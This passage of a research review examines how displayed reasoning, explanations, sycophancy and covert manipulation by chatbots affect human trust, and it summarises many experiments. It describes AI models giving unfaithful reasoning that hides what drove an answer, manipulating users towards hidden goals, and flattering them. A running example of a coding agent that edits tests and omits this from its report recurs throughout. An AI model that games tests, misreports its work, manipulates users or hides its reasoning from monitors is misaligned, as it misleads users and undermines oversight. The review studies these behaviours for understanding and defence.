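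The hiring AI's reasoning lacked a fact that participants had. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the reasoning contains an error. They showed each of 800 online workers one everyday moral scenario (a picture and a short text), along with an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. They chose moral questions because readers cannot easily check the answer. For each scenario, they prepared one verdict that matched the label in their source dataset and one that contradicted it.

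Some participants read reasoning without errors, while others read reasoning with an omission (a missing necessary step), a contradiction, or a hallucination (a detail found in neither the picture nor the text). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

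| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust | Missed the error and gave a rating of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | n/a |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Most people caught contradictions and hallucinations, but about six in ten missed omissions. Some who reported an omission were probably guessing, since 15.5% also reported an error in the clean reasoning. An omission is harder to notice because no sentence is wrong. The coding agent's report left out the edit, which is this kind of flaw.

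Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced without any such manipulation. When the researchers asked the same models to look for errors, the models caught between 30% and 68% of omissions, depending on the model, and between 70% and 94% of contradictions. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the error-free reasoning.

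Participants who noticed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system much less. Among those who read flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 for those who reported the error and 3.12 for those who missed it, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning. Noticing the error may not have caused the distrust, because people who already disliked the verdict may have read more critically, and agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). But the result fits the theory in the previous section that evidence about a method can change a belief only if the observer recognises it as evidence.

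Tone affected how critically people read. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording, so measuring trust alone would have missed the difference between them.

Ordinary users may miss more errors than these participants did, because nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains one. They may also face far more text. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small reasoning model that averages over 15,000 tokens, or fragments of words, on mathematical questions. In their own study, 18 people understood a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

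### False trust when people cannot check the answer

People depend most on an explanation when they have no other way to check the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies this situation using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

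The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Participants saw the answer alone, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation arguing both for and against it. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after the first model had answered. The main measure was:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

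Someone who accepted every answer would score 50%, because half the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
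| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, although the paper's introduction says that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards increased it. With a trace, people accepted about as many wrong answers as before but many more right ones. Wrong answers therefore made up 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0), or 41.9%, of the answers they accepted, compared with 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%, without a trace. On these numbers, the trace was somewhat informative but did not help people reject wrong answers.

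People accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with no explanation. They accepted fewer with the summary, and fewest with the two-sided explanation. These differences are uncertain because each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it.

The researchers also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants found an explanation helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Participants' sense that they understood the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

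Other work supports the idea that people need to see reasons to doubt an answer. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies.

### Explanations that express honesty or fairness

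An explanation can also present the system as principled. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories in photographed meals over 15 rounds. An AI assistant helped them, but it was wrong in four rounds. In each round, participants said whether they thought the assistant would do better than them, chose whether to submit its estimate or their own, and then saw the correct answer.

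Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. The plain style gave the data source and the estimate. The honesty style began with a statement that honesty is important and described the assistant's uncertainty. The transparency style described how the assistant had matched the photograph to similar dishes. The fairness style pointed to possible bias, for example that only Western annotators had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

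The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a participant correctly judged who would do better and chose accordingly. This happened in 55.2% of rounds with fairness explanations, compared with 43.3% for honesty, 41.0% for transparency and 41.8% for the plain style. But honesty explanations, not fairness explanations, raised participants' own ratings of trust. On a 100-point meter, they raised trust by an estimated 8 points or so over the plain style after a wrong answer and about 3 after a right one, so admitting uncertainty seems to have reduced the effect of errors on trust.

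Participants' decisions were only slightly better with fairness explanations than with plain ones. They picked the better estimator in 77.0% of rounds with fairness explanations and 74.5% with plain ones, counting rounds in which they misjudged who would do better but still picked the better estimator. The improvement was mostly in how often their stated beliefs matched their choices. The three styles that mentioned a principle were also more than twice as long as the plain one, so length may explain part of the difference.

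A system can produce the sentence "I think it is important to be honest" whether or not it is honest. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, people gave less weight to claims that the speaker could have made falsely. The calorie experiment does not show whether participants believed the assistant's claim, because they never rated its integrity. Besides claiming a virtue, the fairness explanations gave participants a specific reason they could use to doubt a particular estimate.

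Explanations may do less when people object to the system's purpose. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock predictive-policing system, which suggests where to send patrols. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience each chose locations in eight rounds, and the AI was wrong in half of them. They saw either no explanation or one in text, pictures, or both. No format improved appropriate trust in either group. The officers picked the right location in about four of the eight rounds, and the others in about three.

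Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats. But there were only 12 officers across four conditions, so that difference could easily reflect who happened to be in which group. Among the 180 other participants, the format made no detectable difference to rated trust, though they found the pictures, alone or with text, more useful than no explanation. Twelve of them said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they simply went with the AI's answer.

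The title quotes one participant's remark and does not describe how the officers as a group saw the system. Their average initial trust in predictive policing was fairly high, at 7.2 out of 10. One officer who started at 2 wrote that such use of AI was "fundamentally wrong", but that officer was in the group that received no explanations. The experiment shows that explanations failed to improve decisions, but it only hints that they fail to win over people who think a system is biased. A proper test would need many more such people. Their refusal to be persuaded might also be reasonable, since clearly explaining how a system uses biased crime records does not make the records less biased.

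### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real method

The reasoning an AI system shows people may not be how it reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects what determined the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

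James Chua and Owain Evans reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that R1 acknowledged a cue such as a professor's supposed opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same reasoning training. The rate evidently depends on the cue as well as the model. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

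METR objected that such hints are so simple that models can use them without written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it reported that when models had to work through a complicated hint step by step, their reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. This suggests that stated reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard to do without it.

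Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a model's written reasoning. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), treat it as a useful but fragile means of overseeing AI systems. Palod and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. They cite evidence that a model can reach right answers through reasoning traces with no clear meaning, and that a trace's correctness is only loosely related to the answer's. The two positions are partly compatible. If a coding agent writes that it will edit the tests, the user has good reason to check the test files, but a trace that never mentions the tests does not show that the agent left them alone.

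Many users cannot see the full reasoning trace, because the largest developers do not show it. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary. A reader then depends on the summary to reflect the reasoning accurately, and on the reasoning to reflect the system's actual method.

People also seem unable to tell from the text alone whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. In the exam experiment, participants said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation after the answer was produced. Palod and colleagues also cite *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Manasi Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which found that when people saw the responses separately, they rated those with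 unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

The trust experiments still have some value despite this objection, because users react to an account of a method whether or not it is accurate. But the experiments measure only those reactions and can't show how people would react to the actual method. A user who learned that the displayed steps had played no part in the answer would learn something about the system's honesty, which is closer to the exposed manipulation in the next section.

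### Agreement, trust and integrity

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the AI, though they describe their result as an increase in trust. A participant can agree with the AI because they had already reached the same answer alone. In the policing experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish this kind of agreement from reliance on the AI by also counting how often people switched from their own choice to the AI's. That reliance may come from trust, doubt about one's own answer, or a wish to finish quickly.

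Ratings of trust have a different weakness. Park and colleagues asked whether people would trust a system "to make similar judgments", which mixes confidence in its skill with confidence in its principles. Someone who gives a higher rating after reading the reasoning may think the system is clever, or may think it was being candid by showing its work.

On Lee and See's account, displayed reasoning should affect judgements of integrity in particular, because it is information about a system's process. The five experiments on displayed reasoning and explanations since 2024 cannot test that prediction because they do not report separate scores for competence and integrity. This gap may reflect a wider habit among researchers, who often favoured technical precision over social and ethical considerations in the 43 conference papers on AI trustworthiness that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed.

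## Experiments that expose manipulation, flattery or a hidden goal

Experiments on displayed reasoning seldom measure whether participants think the AI system is honest. Several experiments on flattery and manipulation measure both this and whether the system changed participants' beliefs. The two results can differ, because someone who finds out that a chatbot has been steering them may think much less of it and still hold the belief it steered them towards.

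### Trust while the method is hidden

People tend to trust a chatbot more when it flatters them and they haven't been told that it does. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

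The agreeable version got ratings about 9% higher for moral trust and 8% higher for performance trust than the critical version, a little under half a point each on a scale from 0 to 7. Participants who talked with it were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point.

Flattery therefore raised both judgements. Participants who talked with the agreeable chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked with the critical one. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in trust may come from people disliking a chatbot that told them they were wrong.

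Flattery is common outside the laboratory. In the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Users who notice a difference between chatbots may not see it as flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. One participant said the more sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas" but added that "it could have been the way I prompted". Participants did not notice when flattery had led them to rely too much on the chatbot.

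A hidden goal can be just as hard to detect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants on whether chatbots can steer shoppers towards sponsored products. When the chatbot steered participants covertly, only 22.3% of them reported any bias.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how a chatbot's hidden goals affect users' beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. In four of the six groups, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial, and could choose among manipulative tactics. In the other two, it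 gave balanced advice. In half the groups, the chatbot knew the participant's personal profile.

Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. That average includes movement in both directions and the groups that received balanced advice, so it overstates the effect of manipulation. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief, which is a better indication of the effect.

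Shen and colleagues also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). A warning system that looks for manipulative wording could therefore miss many conversations that change people's minds.

### An interface that names the manipulation

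Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when people learn about the manipulation while it is going on. DISARM is a chat interface that labels an agent's manipulative replies and explains them. The experiment had 488 participants and went as follows:

1. Participants rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", for how true they were and how confident they felt, each from 0 to 100. They also rated AI assistants in general.
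2. They chose a topic to discuss from the two to four on which their ratings of truth and confidence were lowest.
3. They sent seven to ten messages to an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had instructed it to steer them towards a harmful goal without revealing that it had one.
4. After the agent's third reply, DISARM began to disclose the manipulation to 238 participants. The other 250 had an ordinary chat window throughout.
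5. All participants rated the statement again, and then the agent and its advice.
6. The researchers revealed the agent's goal, and participants rated the advice and AI assistants in general once more.

Before each reply, the agent chose which tactic to use, if any, from a list of 17 that included flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It stopped using a tactic after three uses and backed off when a participant resisted. The researchers had made the agent subtler after interviews with 12 people, who often recognised an earlier version's manipulation without help.

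DISARM's first disclosure was a notice in the middle of the screen. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). DISARM also tagged earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic, so participants could see that the manipulation had begun before the warning. After a short tutorial, they could ignore the tags or click a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary kept count of the manipulative replies.

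Participants without disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. Those with disclosures moved 3.3 points, 78% less (d = 0.50). Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so the disclosures do not seem to have left people unsure what to think.

Some of the 15.3-point increase may have happened without the agent. Participants discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again because some were low by chance. This would happen in both groups, so it does not explain the 12-point gap between them.

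The choice of topics may also have contributed to the effect. Three of the eight statements were about AI itself, for example that it can provide emotional support, and a fourth was that companies generally act in users' best interests. Someone who learns that an AI agent is manipulating them has good reason to doubt these statements, whatever the agent argues. Of the 238 participants with disclosures, 100 discussed one of these four topics. But Smith and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between topics, so this probably explains only part of it.

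The experiment also had no honest agent, so it cannot show whether disclosures helped people reject manipulative advice in particular or made them suspicious of all advice that came with a warning.

DISARM's disclosures came from the agent's own plan, which made them unusually well informed. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier agreed with them little more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11). Outside an experiment, a user's software would have no access to a manipulative agent's plan, so the 78% shows what accurate disclosure can achieve but can't be used to predict what a working detector would achieve.

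Even when shown the manipulation, participants rarely confronted the agent about it. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4% disputed what it had said and 40.5% offered no resistance. These figures include messages sent before the notice appeared. Participants who resisted less moved further towards the agent's goal (r = 0.28), but this may be because people who are easy to persuade argue less.

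### Whether perceived competence fell too

Participants rated the agent after the conversation and before the researchers revealed its goal. All the ratings in this table run from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Without disclosures | With disclosures | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 |
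| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Participant plans to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

Smith and colleagues suggest that participants did not necessarily see the agent as less competent, but as less trustworthy in how it used its competence. Their figures only partly support this. Ratings of "capable" fell by a full point, a medium effect. Ratings of "reliable" fell about as much as ratings of "sincere", and "reliable" is a performance item in Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, from which the researchers took these words. On average, ratings fell by about 1.3 points for the two performance items ("reliable" and "capable") and 1.7 points for the two moral ones ("sincere" and "ethical").

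Participants rated the agent lower on both honesty and skill, and the fall was somewhat larger for honesty (0.85) than for skill (0.52). Smith and colleagues did not test whether the two falls differed, but chance would not easily produce a gap this large with 488 participants. The direction of the gap fits the theory that a dishonest act is stronger evidence about honesty than about ability.

The ratings do not show why perceived capability fell. Participants may have inferred that the advice was poor, since they also rated it less accurate (3.76 with disclosures, 4.91 without) and more biased (5.55 with, 4.30 without). Or they may have disliked the agent and rated it lower on everything. "Capable" is also ambiguous, like "skilled" in the coding case, because it could refer to skill at giving advice or skill at persuasion. Asking about each separately would show which one participants were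 rating.

### Learning about the manipulation afterwards

Participants who used the ordinary chat window learned of the manipulation only when the researchers debriefed them. Their average rating of the advice's accuracy then dropped from 4.91 to 3.93, and their intention to act on it from 4.24 to 3.63. Even after the debriefing, both averages were higher than the other group's had been before it (3.76 and 3.23).

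A late discovery thus seems to have done less damage than disclosures during the conversation. Participants may not have wanted to contradict the first ratings they had given a few minutes earlier. A single statement may also be less convincing than tags on successive replies.

Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the original belief again after the debriefing, so the experiment does not show whether a change in belief lasts once people learn that the agent manipulated them.

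The discovery also affected opinions of other AI systems. These are the ratings of AI assistants in general, before the conversation and after the debriefing, again from 1 to 7:

| Statement about AI assistants in general | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
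| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every fall was statistically significant except the fall in belief that AI assistants act in users' best interests among people without disclosures. In both groups, belief in AI assistants' honesty fell more than belief in their competence. Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent eroded trust in AI generally. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment talked with such an agent and then read the debriefing. Without a group that talked with an honest agent, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the conversation and how much from the debriefing.

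People who discover flattery for themselves have mixed reactions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' posts about ChatGPT. About 1.29% of the discussions reported that flattery had damaged trust, and one user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." Some users lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work rested on flattery, while others valued the support.

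The complaint about evaluation is as much about usefulness as honesty. If a chatbot praises every draft, the writer can't use its praise to judge which draft is better. The low percentage is a poor measure of how common such reactions are, because people who post are not typical users and many who lose trust never mention it.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

Most products that disclose anything about a chatbot's behaviour would probably use a general warning, not an interface like DISARM. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with the agreeable version of GPT-4o from the earlier study. One group saw no label, and the other three saw one of these banners above the chat:

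- The basic label stated that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy label warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The sycophancy and impact labels lowered moral trust (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and performance trust (−0.11 for each). They also made the chatbot seem less objective and made people less inclined to use it again. But participants felt just as understood, validated and cared for.

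Neither label detectably changed how right participants thought they had been (d = −0.08 and −0.09) or how willing they were to repair the relationship (d = +0.06 and −0.01). Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence, because people saw the chatbot differently but it affected them about as much as before.

The gap is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. They would count a label as having failed only if its whole 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lay below that level of improvement. For willingness to make amends, the impact label counts as having failed because its interval ends at 0.09. The sycophancy label does not, because its interval ends at 0.17, just above the cutoff. For belief in being right, the intervals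 include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so neither label counts as having failed.

The estimated effects on belief in being right are also close to those on performance trust, which were −0.11 and barely statistically significant. The two effects may not differ just because one is significant and the other is not.

The labels are fairly weak even on the most favourable reading. Judging by the confidence interval in the earlier live experiment, people who talked with the agreeable chatbot were about 0.6 standard deviations more convinced they were right than people who talked with the critical one. A reduction of 0.20 would remove about a third of that difference.

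### Opinion, reliance and belief

The two experiments can be compared on three separate outcomes: what people think of the system, whether they rely on it, and what they believe about the matter they discussed. In this table, all figures are Cohen's d relative to people who saw no disclosure or label, and the figures for the labels give the sycophancy label first:

| Outcome | DISARM | Warning labels |
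|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the system's honesty | Sincere −0.76, ethical −0.85 | Moral trust −0.18, −0.16 |
| Opinion of its skill | Reliable −0.78, capable −0.52 | Performance trust −0.11, −0.11 |
| Intended reliance | Plans to act on the advice −0.52 | Likely to use it again −0.15, −0.11 |
| Belief | Movement towards the agent's goal −0.50 | Belief in being right −0.08, −0.09 |

Someone may change their opinion of a system without relying on it less, like the user who stops trusting the coding agent but keeps using it. Planning to act on one piece of advice also differs from planning to use the chatbot again. Both are intentions, and neither experiment recorded what people did afterwards.

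A person may reject everything an agent recommends and still come away with a different idea of what is normal or risky. Another may resist an agent's argument without recognising it as manipulation. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that awareness alone is a poor measure of whether a disclosure protects people.

### Why disclosure reduced influence in one experiment more than in the other

The simplest explanation is that DISARM was a much stronger treatment. It interrupted the conversation, taught people how to read the tags and pointed to particular phrases, whereas the labels were a sentence or two at the top of the screen. It also changed opinions of the system's honesty four or five times as much as the labels did.

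In DISARM, the effect on belief was about 0.6 times the effect on ratings of honesty. If the same proportion held for the labels, a fall of 0.17 in moral trust would go with a fall of about 0.11 in people's belief that they were right, which is close to the estimates of 0.08 and 0.09. This comparison is rough, and influence may not fall in proportion to trust. But it suggests that the results may differ mainly in size, and that the label experiment was too small to detect the effect one might expect from a label.

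The content of the disclosure may matter as well as its strength. DISARM identified what the agent was doing in a particular reply, while the labels described what the chatbot "may" do. Participants could accept a label and still think that the chatbot agreed with them this time because they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

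Discounting what the chatbot said also has different consequences in the two experiments. In DISARM, the agent argued for a statement the participant had doubted, so a participant who disregarded it could keep their original opinion. A flattering chatbot mostly agrees with what the user already thinks. Users who conclude that it would have agreed with anyone should disregard its agreement and return to their earlier belief. That belief may well be that they were in the right, so even a label that worked perfectly might not lead them to apologise.

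It is hard to say how much influence there was for the labels to remove. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, and participants rated their own conduct only after the conversation, so some of the difference in ratings may have arisen because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves. The label experiment also took ratings only after the conversation, and all its participants talked with the agreeable chatbot. DISARM partly avoids this problem because it measured each person's belief before and after.

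Judgements about oneself may also be harder to change than judgements about the world. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects how people consciously evaluate a chatbot, while flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the labels did not change. They cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who had recognised it as insincere.

Two other studies suggest that the subject matter is not the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants were explicitly warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of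 them. The researchers concluded that this was not enough to make the persuasion recognisable. They suspect that people noticed which products were sponsored but did not connect this to the chatbot's arguments. General warnings were therefore not enough for politics and shopping as well as personal conflicts, which favours the explanation that a disclosure needs to be specific.

Theory also gives reason to expect that awareness will not remove influence entirely. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule while talking with a chatbot that chooses what to say to please them. In delusional spiralling, the user grows steadily more confident in something false. A user who suspects flattery, but does not know how much to expect, is less likely to spiral than one who suspects nothing, and quickly becomes sceptical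 if the chatbot flatters too obviously. Such a user can still spiral, because moderate flattery is harder to distinguish from honest agreement.

None of these studies varied both the kind of disclosure and the kind of belief. An experiment could do so with a single agent by giving each participant either a general warning or tags on particular replies, in a conversation about either a factual claim or the participant's own conduct. If the effect depends on how specific the disclosure is, the tags should reduce the agent's influence in both kinds of conversation. If people resist correction mainly when it threatens their view of themselves, even accurate tags should have little effect in conversations about their own conduct.

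## Experiments on when competence becomes unsettling

People in the DISARM experiment who learned that an agent was manipulating them still rated it as more capable than ethical. Someone who thinks an agent is more capable than honest may well wish it were less capable. Researchers have proposed at least five conditions under which skill makes an agent less welcome: people doubt its morals, they cannot control it, it seems to threaten what makes humans special, it appears to have a mind, or it calculates where they expect commitment.

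Studies of these conditions measure three reactions and often merge them. Unease is a feeling, such as finding a robot eerie. Perceived threat is a belief that the agent could harm something the person values, such as their job or safety. Distrust is an unwillingness to depend on the agent. A programmer might see coding agents as a threat to her job and still trust one with her code. Some questionnaires cannot separate such reactions. Ferrari and colleagues describe research by Kamide and colleagues, who analysed comments from 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of humanlike robots. Kamide and colleagues' scale has a single factor, "Repulsion", for both the fear that robots endanger humanity and the fear that they alter human identity.

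### Doubtful morals

Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, argue that a person's morality tells others what the person is likely to intend, while competence tells them how likely the person is to succeed. Competence is therefore welcome in people with good intentions and less welcome, or even unwelcome, in people with bad ones. A simple formula captures the argument:

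expected value to the observer = s × (q × gain − (1 − q) × loss)

Here s is the chance that the agent achieves its aim and q is the probability that the aim is good. Suppose a good aim would bring the user a gain of 10 and a bad one a loss of 20. Before the user in the coding case discovers the edited tests, q is 0.90, so the part in brackets is 7 and more skill makes the agent more valuable. After the discovery, q is 0.23 and the part in brackets is −13.1, so more skill makes the agent more dangerous. With these figures, skill becomes a liability when q falls below two-thirds. The example exaggerates the danger by assuming that a dishonest agent always aims at something harmful. Most of what a dishonest agent does may be ordinary work, and the user still benefits if it does that work well.

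Landy and colleagues tested the idea in several ways. In this table, the figures are Cohen's d for competence compared with incompetence, except in the last two rows:

| Participants | What they judged | Effect of competence in a moral person | Effect of competence in an immoral person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 students | Overall impression of someone described by two adjectives | Much better (1.88) | Better (1.20) |
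| 640 people online | Overall impression of characters in five short stories | Much better (1.63) | Little different (0.14) |
| 113 students | Whether they would prefer the person to be competent or incompetent | Preferred competent | Preferred incompetent |
| 225 people online | How their impression of "Mike" would change if he were competent | Moderately better | Slightly better if he was slightly immoral, slightly worse if he was very immoral |

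Only the 113 students clearly wanted an immoral person to be incompetent. They were asked directly for a preference, and may have felt that an immoral person did not deserve skills. Landy and colleagues designed the study of Mike to exclude that explanation by asking about impressions. When Mike was very immoral, both competence and incompetence made people's expected impression of him worse, though the effect of competence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.073). In a further study of 250 people, learning that an immoral person was competent made no detectable difference. There is therefore strong evidence that people give an immoral person much less credit for competence, but weaker evidence that they think worse of the person for it.

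The study with short stories also tested the proposed mechanism. Participants rated competent characters as more likely to succeed, by about 2.9 points on a 9-point scale. A greater chance of success improved their impression of moral characters more than twice as much as their impression of immoral ones. But it still slightly improved their impression of immoral characters, whereas the formula implies that a greater chance of success should have worsened that impression.

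The stories left out whether the character succeeded, which corrected a weakness in an earlier study. In 1998, Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues found that people judged immoral characters most harshly when the characters were competent. But the competent characters in that study also achieved their goals, so participants may have been reacting to the greater harm rather than to the competence. The same problem could arise in studies of AI systems if the more skilled system also does more damage.

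All of these studies concerned people, and they measured impressions and preferences rather than trust. They also rest on the assumption that observers can see someone as both immoral and highly competent, which may be difficult. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) reported six studies with 1,567 participants, in which people used information about someone's morality to judge their competence, even though they believed the two were independent. The ratings of "capable" in the DISARM experiment may have fallen for this reason. If discovering a bad method also makes a system seem less skilled, the discovery removes some of the fear that its skill would otherwise cause.

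Landy and colleagues suggest one possible exception, in that people who consider themselves immoral may not always prefer others to be moral, because their goals may differ from a moral person's. A student who wants a chatbot to write an essay that will pass a plagiarism check has little reason to mind that the chatbot is good at deception, as long as it doesn't deceive the student.

### Loss of control

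People may worry about a capable machine even if they don't doubt its morals, because they could not stop it if something went wrong. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed American participants a video of robots performing various tasks. Some participants learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others learned that the robots could only follow commands.

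Those who saw the supposedly autonomous robots perceived robots in general as a greater realistic threat (to jobs, safety and resources) and a greater identity threat (to human distinctiveness). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain these attitudes statistically, and realistic threat was often the better explanation.

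The main objection is that the description combined two properties, working without supervision and being able to disobey. People may not mind a robot that works unsupervised if it still stops when told to. Złotowski and colleagues found that people feel more threatened by a machine that can disobey, but they did not compare robots by how well they performed their tasks, so the experiment does not show whether high skill would make such a machine more threatening.

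Users can learn from discovering an agent's method what these participants learned from a description. If a user tells an agent to leave the test files alone and later discovers that it found a way to change them, the user learns that the agent can disregard an instruction and is skilled enough to do so unnoticed. A later section covers incidents in which capable agents got around restrictions.

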